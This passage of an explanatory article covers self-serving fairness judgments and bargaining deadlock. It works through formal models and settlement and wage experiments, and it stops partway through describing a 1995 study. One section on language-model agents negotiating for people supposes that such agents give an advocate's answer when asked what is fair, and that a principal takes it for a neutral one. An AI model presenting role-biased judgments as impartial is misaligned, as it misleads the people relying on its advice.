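# Self-serving fairness judgments and bargaining impasses between parties with different ideals of fairness

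## Fairness ideals, self-serving judgments and impasse

People who bargain over money, work or the use of a shared resource often appeal to fairness, and they often disagree about what it requires. These disagreements can stop them from making a deal that would have benefited everyone involved. One source of disagreement is bias. People tend to judge whatever division favours them to be fair, and many of them believe it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concluded that this bias is an important cause of failed negotiations. But unbiased people can also disagree, because there are good arguments for more than one principle of fair division.

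Suppose two partners, Dora and Felix, build a booking system for a hotel. Dora works 300 hours and Felix 100. They never agreed how to share the 12,000-euro profit, and the hotel will pay it out only when both have signed a division. If they miss the deadline, each gets only a 1,000-euro cancellation fee. Felix says an equal split is fair because they were partners and ran the same risk. Dora says a split in proportion to hours is fair because she did three quarters of the work. She says she will sign for no less than 8,000 euros, and he says he will sign for no less than 5,000. Their demands exceed the profit by 1,000 euros, and the deadline passes without an agreement.

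The partners faced a bargaining problem because several agreements would have left both better off than no agreement, but they ranked those agreements differently. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no agreement, here 1,000 euros each. The agreement range is the set of divisions that both parties would accept rather than take their disagreement payoffs. If Dora and Felix cared only about money, Dora's share could lie anywhere between 1,000 and 11,000 euros. But if they would really reject anything below their stated minimums, the range is empty. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* gives a similar example with twenty chips, in which one player will give up at most eight and the other will take no fewer than twelve, so no split satisfies both.

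An impasse is a failure to agree although some agreement would leave both parties better off than none. "Better off" refers here to money or other material gain, so a partner who turns down 6,000 euros on principle has still reached an impasse. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, use the word more broadly, for any negotiation that one or both parties break off, and classify impasses by whether both parties, one or neither sees a benefit in them. Refusing an acceptable offer can be good strategy, for example when a negotiator wants to look tough to the rest of the market or when the people they represent are not ready for a deal. Anyone who attributes an impasse to fairness therefore has to check first what each side stood to gain elsewhere by refusing.

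A fairness ideal is a principle that says which division is fair. Felix appeals to equal division, under which every party gets the same share, whatever each put in. Dora appeals to proportional division, under which each party's share matches its share of the contribution or claim. Proportional division is itself ambiguous, as Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, bring out by separating what people invest from the rate of return on it. Suppose that Dora's hours earned 25 euros each and Felix's 45, so that her work brought in 7,500 euros and his 4,500. Dora's fair share is then

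- 6,000 euros under strict egalitarianism, which divides the total equally;
- 9,000 euros under liberal egalitarianism, which holds people responsible only for what they chose, here their hours;
- 7,500 euros under libertarianism, which gives each person what that person produced.

If the partners had worked the same hours at the same rate, each would have received 6,000 euros under all of these ideals. Unequal contributions make dispute possible, and unequal disagreement payoffs can too. Kohnz (2006) concentrates on the latter in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*.

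A person's ideal of fairness cannot be inferred from their demand alone, because most people also want money. Cappelen and colleagues model a person proposing a division as trading off fairness against money. If *m* is the amount the person considers fair, *X* the total, γ the weight on money and β the weight on fairness, the person's preferred share is *m* + (γ/β)*X*. If Dora demands 9,000 euros, she could believe in dividing the total in proportion to hours and put no weight on money. She could just as well believe in equal division and have a ratio γ/β of one quarter, since 6,000 plus a quarter of 12,000 is also 9,000.

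### Three explanations of one deadlock

Felix might insist on equal shares because self-interest has biased his sincere view of what is fair, because he is using fairness as a bargaining tactic, or because he impartially disagrees with Dora about what is fair. Dora might insist on proportional shares for any of the same reasons. Someone who hears only their offers can't tell which reason applies.

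Under biased conviction, Felix's belief that equal shares are fair comes from being the partner who worked less. If he had worked the 300 hours, he would have believed just as firmly in proportional shares. A self-serving fairness judgment shifts like this to favour the judge's side when only the judge's role changes. Such a judgment can be sincere, because the shared risk and the unequal hours are both real considerations and Felix gives more weight to the one that helps him. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to this kind of selective evaluation of information. Because Felix thinks his view is impartial, he sees an offer of 3,000 euros as an attempt to exploit him.

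In bargaining talk, by contrast, Felix does not believe what he says. He may think proportional shares are fair, or have no opinion, but he calls for equal shares because the claim might win him a concession. He would actually accept 3,000 euros. There is then a wide range of deals that both sides would accept, and the talks fail because Dora does not know this or because he holds out a day too long. This explanation is close to the standard one in economics. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Sunstein, 2000) reports that game theorists usually attribute delay to private information. In their account, each side knows its own alternatives and cost of waiting but is unsure of the other's, and uses costly delay to signal how little it needs the deal. The paper adds that the theory is difficult to test because satisfactory measures of the parties' uncertainty are rare.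 It also describes impasse as somewhat paradoxical, because negotiations tend to be long and give the parties ample opportunity to interact.

Under impartial disagreement, Felix would defend equal shares and Dora proportional ones, whichever partner each had been. In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Sen (2009) illustrates how this can happen with three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and another made it with her own labour. Sen holds that none of these claims can be dismissed immediately, and that more than one competing principle may survive critical examination. The New Republic's review of the book, *The Ideal and the Real*, notes that each child can appeal to a grand theory of justice that began from an apparently impartial position. Utilitarians, for instance, would give the flute to the child who can play it.

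Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define normative disagreement as disagreement over which principle should select among outcomes that are all better for both parties than no deal. They call a principle impartial if it rates an outcome the same when the parties swap places. Suppose one possible agreement pays the parties 15 and 10 and another pays them 1 and 11. An impartial principle must rate (15, 10) exactly as highly as its mirror image (10, 15), which is better for both parties than (1, 11). So no impartial principle that also ranks an outcome higher when both parties gain can favour (1, 11), and a party that insists on it is arguing from self-interest.

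If the choice is instead between (4, 1) and (2, 2), swapping the parties doesn't settle it, because neither agreement is better for both parties than the other or the other's mirror image. Maximising the sum of the payoffs favours (4, 1), with a total of 5 against 4. Maximising the worse-off party's payoff favours (2, 2). Maximising the product of the payoffs, a principle economists name after John Nash, favours tossing a fair coin between the two agreements, because the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either agreement alone gives 4. All three principles are impartial, and two parties who hold different ones can fail to agree without either being at fault.

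Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a party that sincerely believes its position is fair can be harder to move than one that is acting strategically. *Bargaining and social norms (1989)*, a chapter of *The Cement of Society*, describes two opposite effects of fairness norms on wage bargaining. A norm that both sides accept can help them settle on one of many possible agreements. Competing norms that favour different groups can produce an impasse, because belief in a norm makes people self-righteous. The chapter concludes that the parties would sometimes reach agreement more easily if they left fairness out and bargained from credible threats alone.

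### What would tell them apart

Two comparisons distinguish the explanations. The first is between what Felix tells Dora is fair and what he says when his answer cannot affect his share. Researchers base their tests of sincerity on this comparison. The second is between his private judgment and the one he would have made in Dora's position.

| Explanation | Felix to Dora, after 100 hours | Felix in private, after 100 hours | Felix in private, had he worked 300 hours |
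|---|---|---|---|
| Biased conviction | Equal | Equal | Proportional |
| Bargaining talk | Equal | Proportional, or no view | The same as after 100 hours |
| Impartial disagreement | Equal | Equal | Equal |

Identifying a self-serving fairness judgment requires both comparisons. If Felix's private answer is sincere, he is not bluffing, but he could still be either biased or impartial. A change in his public claims when his role changes does not separate bias from bluffing, because in either case he would publicly switch to proportional shares after working 300 hours.

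Felix can go through the project only once, so researchers compare many people. A role-timing test tells people their side either before or after they study the case, and compares their judgments. Those who learn it afterwards have read the facts with no side to favour. In a role-reversal test, the same judge or matched judges assess the same case from each side in turn. Roles should be assigned at random, because people outside the laboratory partly choose their roles, and someone who already believes that effort deserves reward may put in more hours for that reason. If Dora did this, her ideal would match her interest even though her interest did not cause it.

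More than one explanation can also apply to the same person in a real dispute. Felix might tell Dora that his fair share is 6,000 euros while privately thinking it is 5,000, so he knowingly overstates his claim by 1,000. Whether his private estimate is biased depends on what share someone with nothing to gain would consider fair for him.

### Why a charge of bias needs a neutral baseline

Suppose Dora sincerely believes her fair share is 9,000 euros, and Felix sincerely believes it is 6,000. The gap shows that they disagree, but not whose judgment has shifted. Finding that out requires a neutral baseline, which is the judgment of the same case by people with no stake in it. If these people also arrive at 9,000, nothing suggests that Dora is biased, and the whole gap lies on Felix's side. If they arrive at 7,500, Dora and Felix each differ from the baseline by 1,500. Even without a baseline,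 random assignment to roles can show that roles move judgments on average, but measuring how far each role has moved them requires one.

Some people doubt that such a standard exists. Konow (2006), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, cites a magazine column in which the economist Milton Friedman says that a fair price means a high price to the seller and a low price to the buyer, with no objective standard between them. Konow replies that this fails to distinguish people who have a stake from people who don't, and that the idea of biased fairness implies an unbiased kind. He models the unbiased kind on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an observer who knows the relevant facts and has no interest in the outcome. The philosopher John Rawls had approached impartiality differently, by asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their own place in society. The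 spectator is more practical for measurement, because a researcher can find people who never worked on the booking system but cannot make Dora forget that she did.

Real spectators only approximate the ideal. They may identify with one side, have heard a slanted account, or fill gaps in the facts with different assumptions. Konow therefore calls them "quasi-spectators" and proposes checking whether their answers converge as they receive more relevant information, which would be evidence of an underlying common standard.

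The check assumes that spectators share a set of values, a point on which Konow and Sen differ. If several principles survive scrutiny, well-informed neutral judges may still disagree. Half of them might give Dora 6,000 euros and half 9,000. None of them would consider the average of 7,500 fair, and it would be wrong to call either partner biased for departing from it. The baseline is then a range of defensible answers, and bias within that range can be detected only if a person's judgment shifts with their role. Sen, following Smith, also warns that people with no stake in a dispute can share the customs of those who have one, so a panel that is neutral between Dora and Felix may still be parochial.

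### Delegates with no money of their own

Software has begun to take part in this kind of bargaining. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of text, and a language model agent is such a model set to act in a task, such as making and answering offers. When an agent bargains for a person or organization, the agent is the delegate and the party it represents is the principal. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts for companies. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Meta's agent Muse as a sign that consumers want agents to buy things for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* used delegates for both buyers and sellers in a week-long marketplace for the AI company's employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026),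 its model Claude first interviewed the employees about their target prices and the negotiating style they wanted. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported that by October 2026 Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

AI systems that bargain for people have no money of their own to gain, but they can still make self-serving fairness judgments. A judgment is self-serving if it shifts with the role, and an instruction to act for the buyer assigns a role. Models have also learned from a great deal of text in which people argue their own side, so a role may prompt them to make that side's arguments. A principal who asks such a delegate what a fair price would be may receive an advocate's answer and take it for a neutral one. Impartial systems with no stake in the outcome can also disagree about fairness. Stastny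 and colleagues describe a case in which principals reasonably disagree about what is fair and separately train their systems on different principles, and the systems then fail to coordinate when they meet.

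## Models of how fairness disagreement prevents agreement

Parties who disagree about what is fair can still reach a deal. Dora may think that 9,000 of the 12,000 euros is her fair share and Felix that 6,000 is his, and they may still sign for 7,500 and 4,500, because each prefers that to a 1,000-euro cancellation fee. A model of impasse has to explain why parties like these sometimes fail to agree. Opinions about fairness might raise what a party expects to get without a deal, or make a party refuse deals that pay more than no deal would. Either effect can leave the agreement range empty.

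### Optimism about a court

Lawsuits show how expectations matter. A plaintiff who thinks that justice requires a large award may also expect the judge to grant one. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, worked out how much optimism a settlement can survive. Suppose the plaintiff expects the court to award *A*ₚ and would spend *c*ₚ on the trial. Going to court is then worth *A*ₚ − *c*ₚ, and the plaintiff will not settle for less. The defendant expects to pay an award of *A*d and costs of *c*d, and so will settle for anything up to *A*d + *c*d. An amount that suits both exists only if *A*ₚ − *c*ₚ is no larger than *A*d + *c*d, which rearranges to

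*A*ₚ − *A*d ≤ *c*ₚ + *c*d.

The parties can settle only if the award the plaintiff expects exceeds the award the defendant expects by no more than the combined costs of continuing the dispute, which they save by settling.

In Shavell's example, a winning plaintiff would receive $10,000, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500. The defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning. If the plaintiff agrees, they can settle for anything between $4,000 and $6,500. If the plaintiff thinks the chance is 60%, the range starts at $5,000. The range disappears once the plaintiff's estimate passes 75%. At 80%, for example, the plaintiff wants at least $7,000 but the defendant will pay at most $6,500, so they go to trial.

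Here each side pays its own costs, as is usual in America. Under the British rule the loser pays both sides' costs, so an optimistic party also expects the opponent to bear the costs. This added optimism makes the range in the same example disappear above 70%.

Shavell assumes that the parties care only about money, are neutral towards risk, bargain at no cost and settle whenever some amount suits both. Parties who disliked risk would give up some money to avoid a trial, so they could settle despite a wider gap in expectations. Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, accept the further criticism that early models like Shavell's ignored what each side could learn from the other's estimate. A plaintiff who took the defendant's estimate of 50% seriously would have to reconsider their own estimate of 80%. Optimism therefore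 blocks a settlement only if the parties remain optimistic after learning each other's estimates.

The gap can also arise without bias. *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) describes a model by Priest and Klein in which both sides make honest random errors. Cases reach court when the plaintiff's estimate happens to be much higher than the defendant's. A trial alone is therefore not evidence that either side's sense of fairness was self-serving.

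### Aversion to unfair deals

Fairness has a more direct effect if people dislike accepting less than they think they deserve. Let *f* be a party's fair share, *x* what a deal pays it and *d* its disagreement payoff. Suppose that every unit by which *x* falls short of *f* feels as bad as losing *b* further units of money. The party then values the deal at

*x* − *b* · max(0, *f* − *x*).

A deal that pays the fair share or more causes no such loss. Without a deal the party simply gets *d*, which we take to be no more than *f*. For a deal that pays less than *f*, the value works out at (1 + *b*)*x* − *bf*, and the party accepts if this is at least *d*. Its minimum is therefore

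*x* ≥ (*d* + *bf*)/(1 + *b*).

The party's minimum is a weighted average of the disagreement payoff *d* and the fair share *f*. If *b* is zero, the party accepts anything that pays at least *d*. As *b* grows, the minimum rises towards *f*.

Now let two parties with the same *b* divide 100. Write *F* for the sum of their fair shares and *D* for the sum of their disagreement payoffs. Their minimums add up to (*D* + *bF*)/(1 + *b*), and an agreement exists only if that sum is no more than 100. Multiplying out gives *D* + *bF* ≤ 100 + 100*b*. If *F* is above 100, this becomes

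*b* ≤ (100 − *D*)/(*F* − 100).

The numerator is the parties' joint gain from a deal, and the denominator is the amount by which the sum of the shares they each consider fair exceeds the total.

If the parties see 70 and 50 as their fair shares, *F* is 120. When both get nothing without a deal, they deadlock only if *b* is above 5. With a *b* of 4, they will accept as little as 56 and 40, which leaves 4 to bargain over. When each would get 20 without a deal, *D* is 40 and any *b* above 3 causes deadlock. With a *b* of 4, they now insist on at least 60 and 44, which add up to more than the 100 available. Better alternatives to a deal can therefore make agreement impossible even if neither party's view of fairness changes.

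A *b* of 5 is a strong aversion. It means someone who thinks 70 is their fair share would turn down 58 and get nothing.

The formula assumes that both parties have the same *b*. If they don't, each party's minimum has to be calculated separately. With fair shares of 9,000 and 6,000 euros and a cancellation fee of 1,000 each, Dora's minimum of 8,000 corresponds to a *b* of 7, and Felix's minimum of 5,000 to a *b* of 4. If Felix had cared only about money, he would have signed for anything above 1,000, and Dora's convictions would have cost him money without preventing the deal.

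### What people feel when talks fail

The result also depends on the assumption that people feel no unfairness when talks fail. Suppose a party resents any shortfall from its fair share, whether or not there is a deal. Failing to agree is then worth *d* − *b*(*f* − *d*) to that party. The term *bf* now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the party accepts any deal that pays at least *d*. Disagreement about fairness, however strong, then never empties the agreement range.

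Kohnz proved a similar result for an ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes one offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. In her model, players compare their own payoff with the other's, even after a rejection. Bargaining fails only because some proposers are unaware of their own bias and assume that the responder shares their idea of fairness.

Suppose that without a deal the responder gets 40 out of a possible 100 and the proposer gets nothing. The proposer thinks equal shares are fair. The responder thinks he should stay 40 ahead, which means 70 for him and 30 for her. Each loses one point of value for every point by which the gap between their payoffs is less favourable to them than they think fair, and neither minds being ahead. The responder will then accept 60 or more, and the proposer would rather let him have as much as 80 than have no deal. But if she thinks he also believes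 in equal shares, she calculates that he will accept as little as 47. She offers that and he refuses, although any offer between 60 and 80 would have left both better off. With more rounds, she might learn from the refusal that his idea of fairness differs from hers, unless she attributed it to greed.

Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on what people resent. People who object to being exploited can escape by walking away, but those who feel owed money for work already done will still resent not having it.

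### Commitment to different principles

Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, proved a general version of the deadlock result. If the shares two people consider fair for themselves add up to more than the total, and both put enough weight on fairness, every possible division leaves at least one of them preferring no deal. If those shares add up to exactly the total, an agreement always exists, because both would accept the division they consider fair. In their worked examples, they assume that a breakdown involves no unfairness, as in the derivation above. They argue that after a breakdown people carry on as if the bargaining had never happened, but concede that the assumption is open to dispute.

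In these examples the total is 1 and a person with fair share *s* values a deal at *x* − β(*x* − *s*)², where β is the weight on fairness. Squaring makes small departures from fairness cheap and large ones expensive. It also means that people can object to receiving too much. The smallest share a person accepts is

[1 + 2β*s* − √(1 + 4β*s*)]/(2β).

Birkeland and Tungodden imagine two executives who have to divide a bonus. One produced four times as much as the other, but the other's product sold at twelve times the price and brought in three quarters of the revenue. The first wants 80% because she thinks only the amount produced should count. The second wants 75% because he thinks people should keep the value they generate. If both put a weight of β = 8 on fairness, she insists on at least 54% and he insists on at least 50%, so they can't reach a deal because their minimum shares add up to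 more than the whole bonus.

The paper treats this weight as realistic because two earlier studies estimated averages of 6.0 and 7.7. But the threshold in the example is about 6.6, which falls between these estimates. The executives deadlock at 7.7, but at 6.0 they would accept 51% and 47% and could reach a deal. The prediction also depends heavily on how far apart the parties are and on how the model treats small departures from fairness. The table gives the weight above which no agreement exists. The weights for linear and squared losses are in different units, so only the pattern within each column is comparable.

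| Fair shares, out of 100 | Linear loss, *D* = 0 | Linear loss, *D* = 40 | Squared loss, no deal worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | 10 | 6 | about 200 |
| 70 and 50 | 5 | 3 | about 50 |
| 75 and 75 | 2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 80 and 75 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.6 |

With squared losses and average weights on fairness, two people deadlock only if each claims about three quarters as a fair share. Fair shares of 70 and 50 would cause a deadlock only between people who care about fairness far more than average. In an experiment with earned money by the same researchers, bargaining lasted longer on average when contributions differed, but it did not end in deadlock over principle.

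Below the threshold, a stronger belief in your own fair share can get you a better deal in this model. Birkeland and Tungodden predict the settlement with the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Suppose your opponent thinks 75% is their fair share and has a β of 7. If you care only about money, you get 32%. If you also think your fair share is 75%, and have the same β, you get 50%. Raising your β further increases your share to 51% at most, and above about 9.2 there is no deal, so the extra conviction gains you little and risks impasse. If both sides believe in equal division, they split equally however much they care about fairness.

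### Fair enough

Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, also build fairness into the Nash solution. In their model, each party treats some fraction μ of its fair share as fair enough, and the predicted deal maximises the product of the two parties' gains above these floors. If the parties have equal bargaining power and the same μ, the one with the larger fair share gets half the total plus half of μ times the difference between the fair shares, and the other gets the rest. For example, if the total is 100, the fair shares are 70 and 50, and μ is 0.8, then the floors are 56 and 40 and the predicted deal is 58 and 42.

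The linear model gave these same floors for a *b* of 4. When disagreement payoffs are zero, the two models are equivalent for any deal that pays each side less than its fair share, with μ equal to *b*/(1 + *b*). Deadlock at a *b* above 5 therefore corresponds to deadlock at a μ above five sixths.

Luhan and colleagues derive fair shares from ideals like those of Cappelen and colleagues. Under their rule, each person keeps the income he or she is responsible for, and the two split the rest equally. If one person has earned 23 euros and the other 10, a libertarian claim by the higher earner is 23 euros and an egalitarian claim by the lower earner is 16.50. These claims total 39.50 euros, but the two have only 33 to divide. They can agree only if both will settle for about 84% of their claims or less.

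Luhan and colleagues estimated a μ of about 0.99 from deals that people accepted in an experiment. Read literally, this would mean that hardly anyone gives way, and that talks fail whenever the claims exceed the total by little more than 1%. For contributions of 60 and 40, for example, the claims that best fit the data would be the full 60 for the higher contributor and about 45 for the lower one. The formula then predicts a deal of roughly 57 and 43, but the floors are 59 and 45, so both people would be accepting less than the model defines as fair enough. The formula still describes the outcomes of successful bargains well, but it can't be used to predict which bargains fail, because the estimate came only from those that succeeded.

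### Reference points and deadlines

Gallice (2011), in *Self-serving biased reference points*, assumes that people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with a reference point, and that a shortfall hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A self-serving bias raises the reference point. Gallice proves that this causes no additional trials in a lawsuit, even though it makes any compromise disappointing to parties who are already too optimistic.

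This is because each side's reference point is what it expects from the trial. Suppose the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, and the plaintiff expects an award of 120 for a win while the defendant expects 90. A trial would cost the plaintiff 8 and the defendant 3. The plaintiff then expects to net 52 from a trial, and the defendant expects to pay 48 in total. Both would do worse by settling at the midpoint, 50, than they expect to do at trial, so they would go to court even if they cared only about money. Disappointment only strengthens that preference. If trial costs were high enough that both preferred the midpoint to the trial they expect, the midpoint would feel like a gain to both, and they would settle. A standard of fairness creates new deadlocks only if it is higher than what a party expects to get without a deal, as *f* is higher than *d* in the linear model.

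Gallice also proposes a test for bias: if people's reference points add up to more than there is to divide, at least one of them must be biased. According to this test, if four people expect 40%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the same sum, at least three of them are biased. But the test works only if unbiased people always make compatible claims, and impartial people can disagree about what is fair. Dora's and Felix's claims add up to 15,000 euros when there are only 12,000 to divide, even if neither partner is biased.

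Parties whose fair shares are compatible can also be slow to agree. In *Time-varying fairness concerns, delay, and disagreement in bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Keskin, 2018), this can happen because people care less about unfair treatment as a deadline approaches. The reason may be that an opponent who foresees this change gains by waiting. In the linear model, someone with a fair share of 60 and a disagreement payoff of zero insists on at least 48 if *b* is 4, but only 30 once *b* has fallen to 1.

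### Impasse without a fairness motive

Private information can also prevent agreement, even when neither side cares about fairness and some settlements would benefit both. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are both rational and agree that losses of 20 and 80 are equally likely, but only the plaintiff knows which occurred. A court would award exactly the loss, and a trial costs each side 5. The plaintiff will therefore accept 15 if the loss was 20 and 75 if it was 80. A defendant who offers 75 always settles. One who offers 15 settles half the time and otherwise pays 85 in court, an average of 50. Offering 15 is cheaper, so half the cases go to trial, although settling each one would have saved the two sides 10 in total.

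Private information and bias can also operate together, as in the model of Landeo and colleagues. The plaintiff knows the size of the financial loss and the defendant doesn't, and each has a self-serving belief about the compensation a court would add for harm such as pain. Neither notices the bias, so each bargains as if the other shared its belief. Bias on either side makes a trial more likely. It also helps litigants hold out for tough terms, but it leaves the plaintiff worse off. A legal cap on compensation for such harm can even increase disputes if it seems low to the defendant and high to the plaintiff relative to what each had expected.

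Commitment tactics are harder to tell apart from fairness. A union leader who publicly promises her members 70 may lose standing for every point she then concedes. If she loses *b* per point and nothing when the talks fail, the least she will accept is (*d* + 70*b*)/(1 + *b*), the same as for someone who sincerely believes 70 is fair. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargaining on this principle, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Parties choose how far to commit themselves through their demands, and they lose something by conceding. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but others may take longer.

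Delays can also occur because a bargainer loses track of time. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025), such a bargainer can rationally reject a final offer just before the deadline.

Overconfidence can produce incompatible claims even when people share a principle of fairness. If Dora and Felix both believe in shares proportional to work, but she thinks she did 80% of it and he thinks he did 35%, their claims add up to 115%. They agree on the principle but disagree about how much each of them did. In *Over My Dead Body*, Bénabou and Tirole suggest that such beliefs might persist despite damaging breakdowns in bargaining because people value their self-esteem and their hopes for the future.

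In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested the effect of overconfidence on bargaining by giving participants an easy or a hard quiz first. An easy quiz tends to make people overestimate their rank, because they forget that everyone else found it easy too. Pairs failed to agree in 15% of cases after the easy quiz and 4% after the hard one. Participants who took the easy quiz also disagreed more about what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, so overconfidence may have caused impasses partly by changing their judgments of fairness.

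After the easy quiz, only pairs with the smaller of two possible sums to divide failed to agree, and 28% of those pairs did. The linear model doesn't predict this, because if disagreement payoffs are zero, doubling the total and both fair shares leaves the condition for deadlock unchanged. But participants also learned from a small sum that they and their partner had together done worse than average, and those who were sure of their own performance could easily blame their partner.

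## Settlement and wage-bargaining experiments

Researchers have tested whether self-serving views of fairness cause impasses by assigning people to sides in a simulated dispute and making delay expensive. Both sides read the same facts, so private information about the case cannot be the cause of an impasse. Participants state privately what they consider fair, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

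### A simulated strike

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had 21 pairs of business students bargain over wages at a small steel firm. One student in each pair represented the union and the other represented management. Both read the same five-page description of the firm and its recent negotiations. Each then wrote down what wage a neutral third party would consider fair. The other side did not see this answer, and the students knew it would not affect their grades, which depended on the deal they got.

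The pairs exchanged written offers without speaking, and each exchange counted as a day. If the offers overlapped, the midpoint became the wage. After two days without a deal, a strike began, and its total cost to both sides grew with every day. If the strike lasted 20 days, management's last offer became the wage. The experiment therefore measured costly delay rather than complete failure to agree.

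On average, union representatives thought a wage of $10.61 was fair, and management representatives thought $10.46 was fair. The strikes lasted 7.4 days on average, which was expensive relative to the 15-cent difference. Each dollar on the wage was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million, so 15 cents was worth $600,000 to the union and cost management $750,000. Under the exercise's cost formulas, a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000.

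Pairs that disagreed more about the fair wage also had longer strikes. The best-fitting line predicted 5.4 days of strike for a pair that agreed, plus 13.6 days for each dollar of disagreement. The average gap of 15 cents therefore corresponded to only about two extra days. Most of the striking had some other cause, such as ordinary haggling by people who could not talk to each other. The estimate is also very imprecise. The test statistics imply that it was based on only 18 pairs, and the results are compatible with anything from about 1 to 26 days per dollar.

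In the second, larger experiment, 90 pairs of participants represented a teachers' union and a school board and bargained over a salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Half the pairs received background information about the dispute, including the teachers' larger classes and the board's free day care. A separate group of 28 readers had judged this information neutral between the sides. Thompson and Loewenstein also varied whether a strike cost both sides the same or cost one of them 50% more. Half the pairs gave their view of a fair salary before bargaining and half afterwards.

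Only four pairs avoided a strike, and the average strike lasted 9.9 days. Before bargaining, the teachers' representatives thought about $25,250 was fair and the board's thought about $24,895 was, a gap of $355. Among pairs asked after bargaining what was fair, the gap was $170. The correlation between a pair's gap and the length of its strike was 0.50 for pairs asked beforehand and 0.07 for pairs asked afterwards. Bargaining may have brought the two sides' views closer together, or people may have adjusted their idea of fairness to fit the deal they got. In both cases, fairness judgments collected after a deal are poor evidence of what drove people during the talks.

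The background information was expected to increase the bias by giving each side more material to interpret in its own favour. It raised the salary that the teachers' representatives considered fair from $25,122 to $25,273, but did not significantly change the board's view. Pairs with the information were about half as likely to settle on the obvious compromise of $25,000 (22% against 43%), but they did not have longer strikes than other pairs. Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that more information can inflame a dispute, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Equal strike costs were expected to produce the smallest gap, but the gap was $217 when costs were equal, $164 when a strike cost the teachers more and $404 when it cost the board more.

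After the talks, participants who had received the background information listed every fact they could remember. They recalled an average of 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. The more a board representative's recall favoured the board, the lower the salary they considered fair, by about $37 for each extra fact in the board's favour. The relationship was not statistically significant for the teachers. When participants rated the importance of the facts they remembered, they did not favour their own side. This suggests that people are more likely to forget inconvenient facts than to remember and dismiss them. But participants might have remembered their own side's facts better simply because they had just spent up to 20 rounds arguing its case.

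### The motorcycle case

*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) used a lawsuit instead of a wage dispute, and several later experiments reused its materials. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the case file as legally simple but factually ambiguous. The car hit the motorcycle from behind at a junction with poor sight lines, and nobody saw the impact. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, but witnesses disagree about whether it affected his driving. The motorcyclist may have been careless in entering the junction, and under Texas law he gets nothing if he was more at fault than the driver. His claim for pain and suffering also looks high given his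 medical records.

Both parties receive the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps, and each knows the other has them. They also learn that a judge has read the same material and set an award, which stays secret until the end of the session. Before negotiating, each party privately predicts this award and says what settlement it considers fair.

According to Autor's (2006) teaching notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants, and the defendant started with $10. A prediction within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and submitted simultaneous bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; otherwise, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they kept negotiating. If a pair had no deal after the sixth exchange of bids, the judge's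 award applied, and by then each side had paid $25,000 in fees.

The secret award was $30,560. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, writes that it came from an actual judge in Texas. Stark and Milyavsky, who reused the file, write that an expert in civil litigation valued the case and that the judge was a cover story for participants. The comparison between plaintiffs and defendants is valid either way, but the figure is a weak neutral baseline because it is one person's opinion of an ambiguous file.

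The 1993 experiment randomly assigned 160 undergraduates and law students to the two roles. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*, report the averages. Plaintiffs predicted an award of $38,953 and defendants one of $24,426, a gap of $14,527. When asked what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair, plaintiffs said $37,028 and defendants $19,318, a gap of about $17,700. Defendants put the fair settlement about $5,100 below the award they expected, and plaintiffs put it about $1,900 below, so neither side treated its forecast of the court's decision as the fair amount.

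The pairs with larger gaps between their fairness judgments took longer to settle and were more likely to reach an impasse. Thompson and Loewenstein found the same pattern. Neither result shows that the gaps caused the difficulty in settling, because a stubborn person might both name a high figure as fair and refuse to compromise, without the first causing the second. Researchers can't rule this out if they only measure people's judgments and then observe them bargaining.

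### Learning one's role late

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) varied when public policy and law students learned their roles in a negotiation. One group learned their roles first, then read the file, predicted the award, judged what was fair and negotiated. The other group read the file and made both judgments before learning their roles, just before the negotiation.

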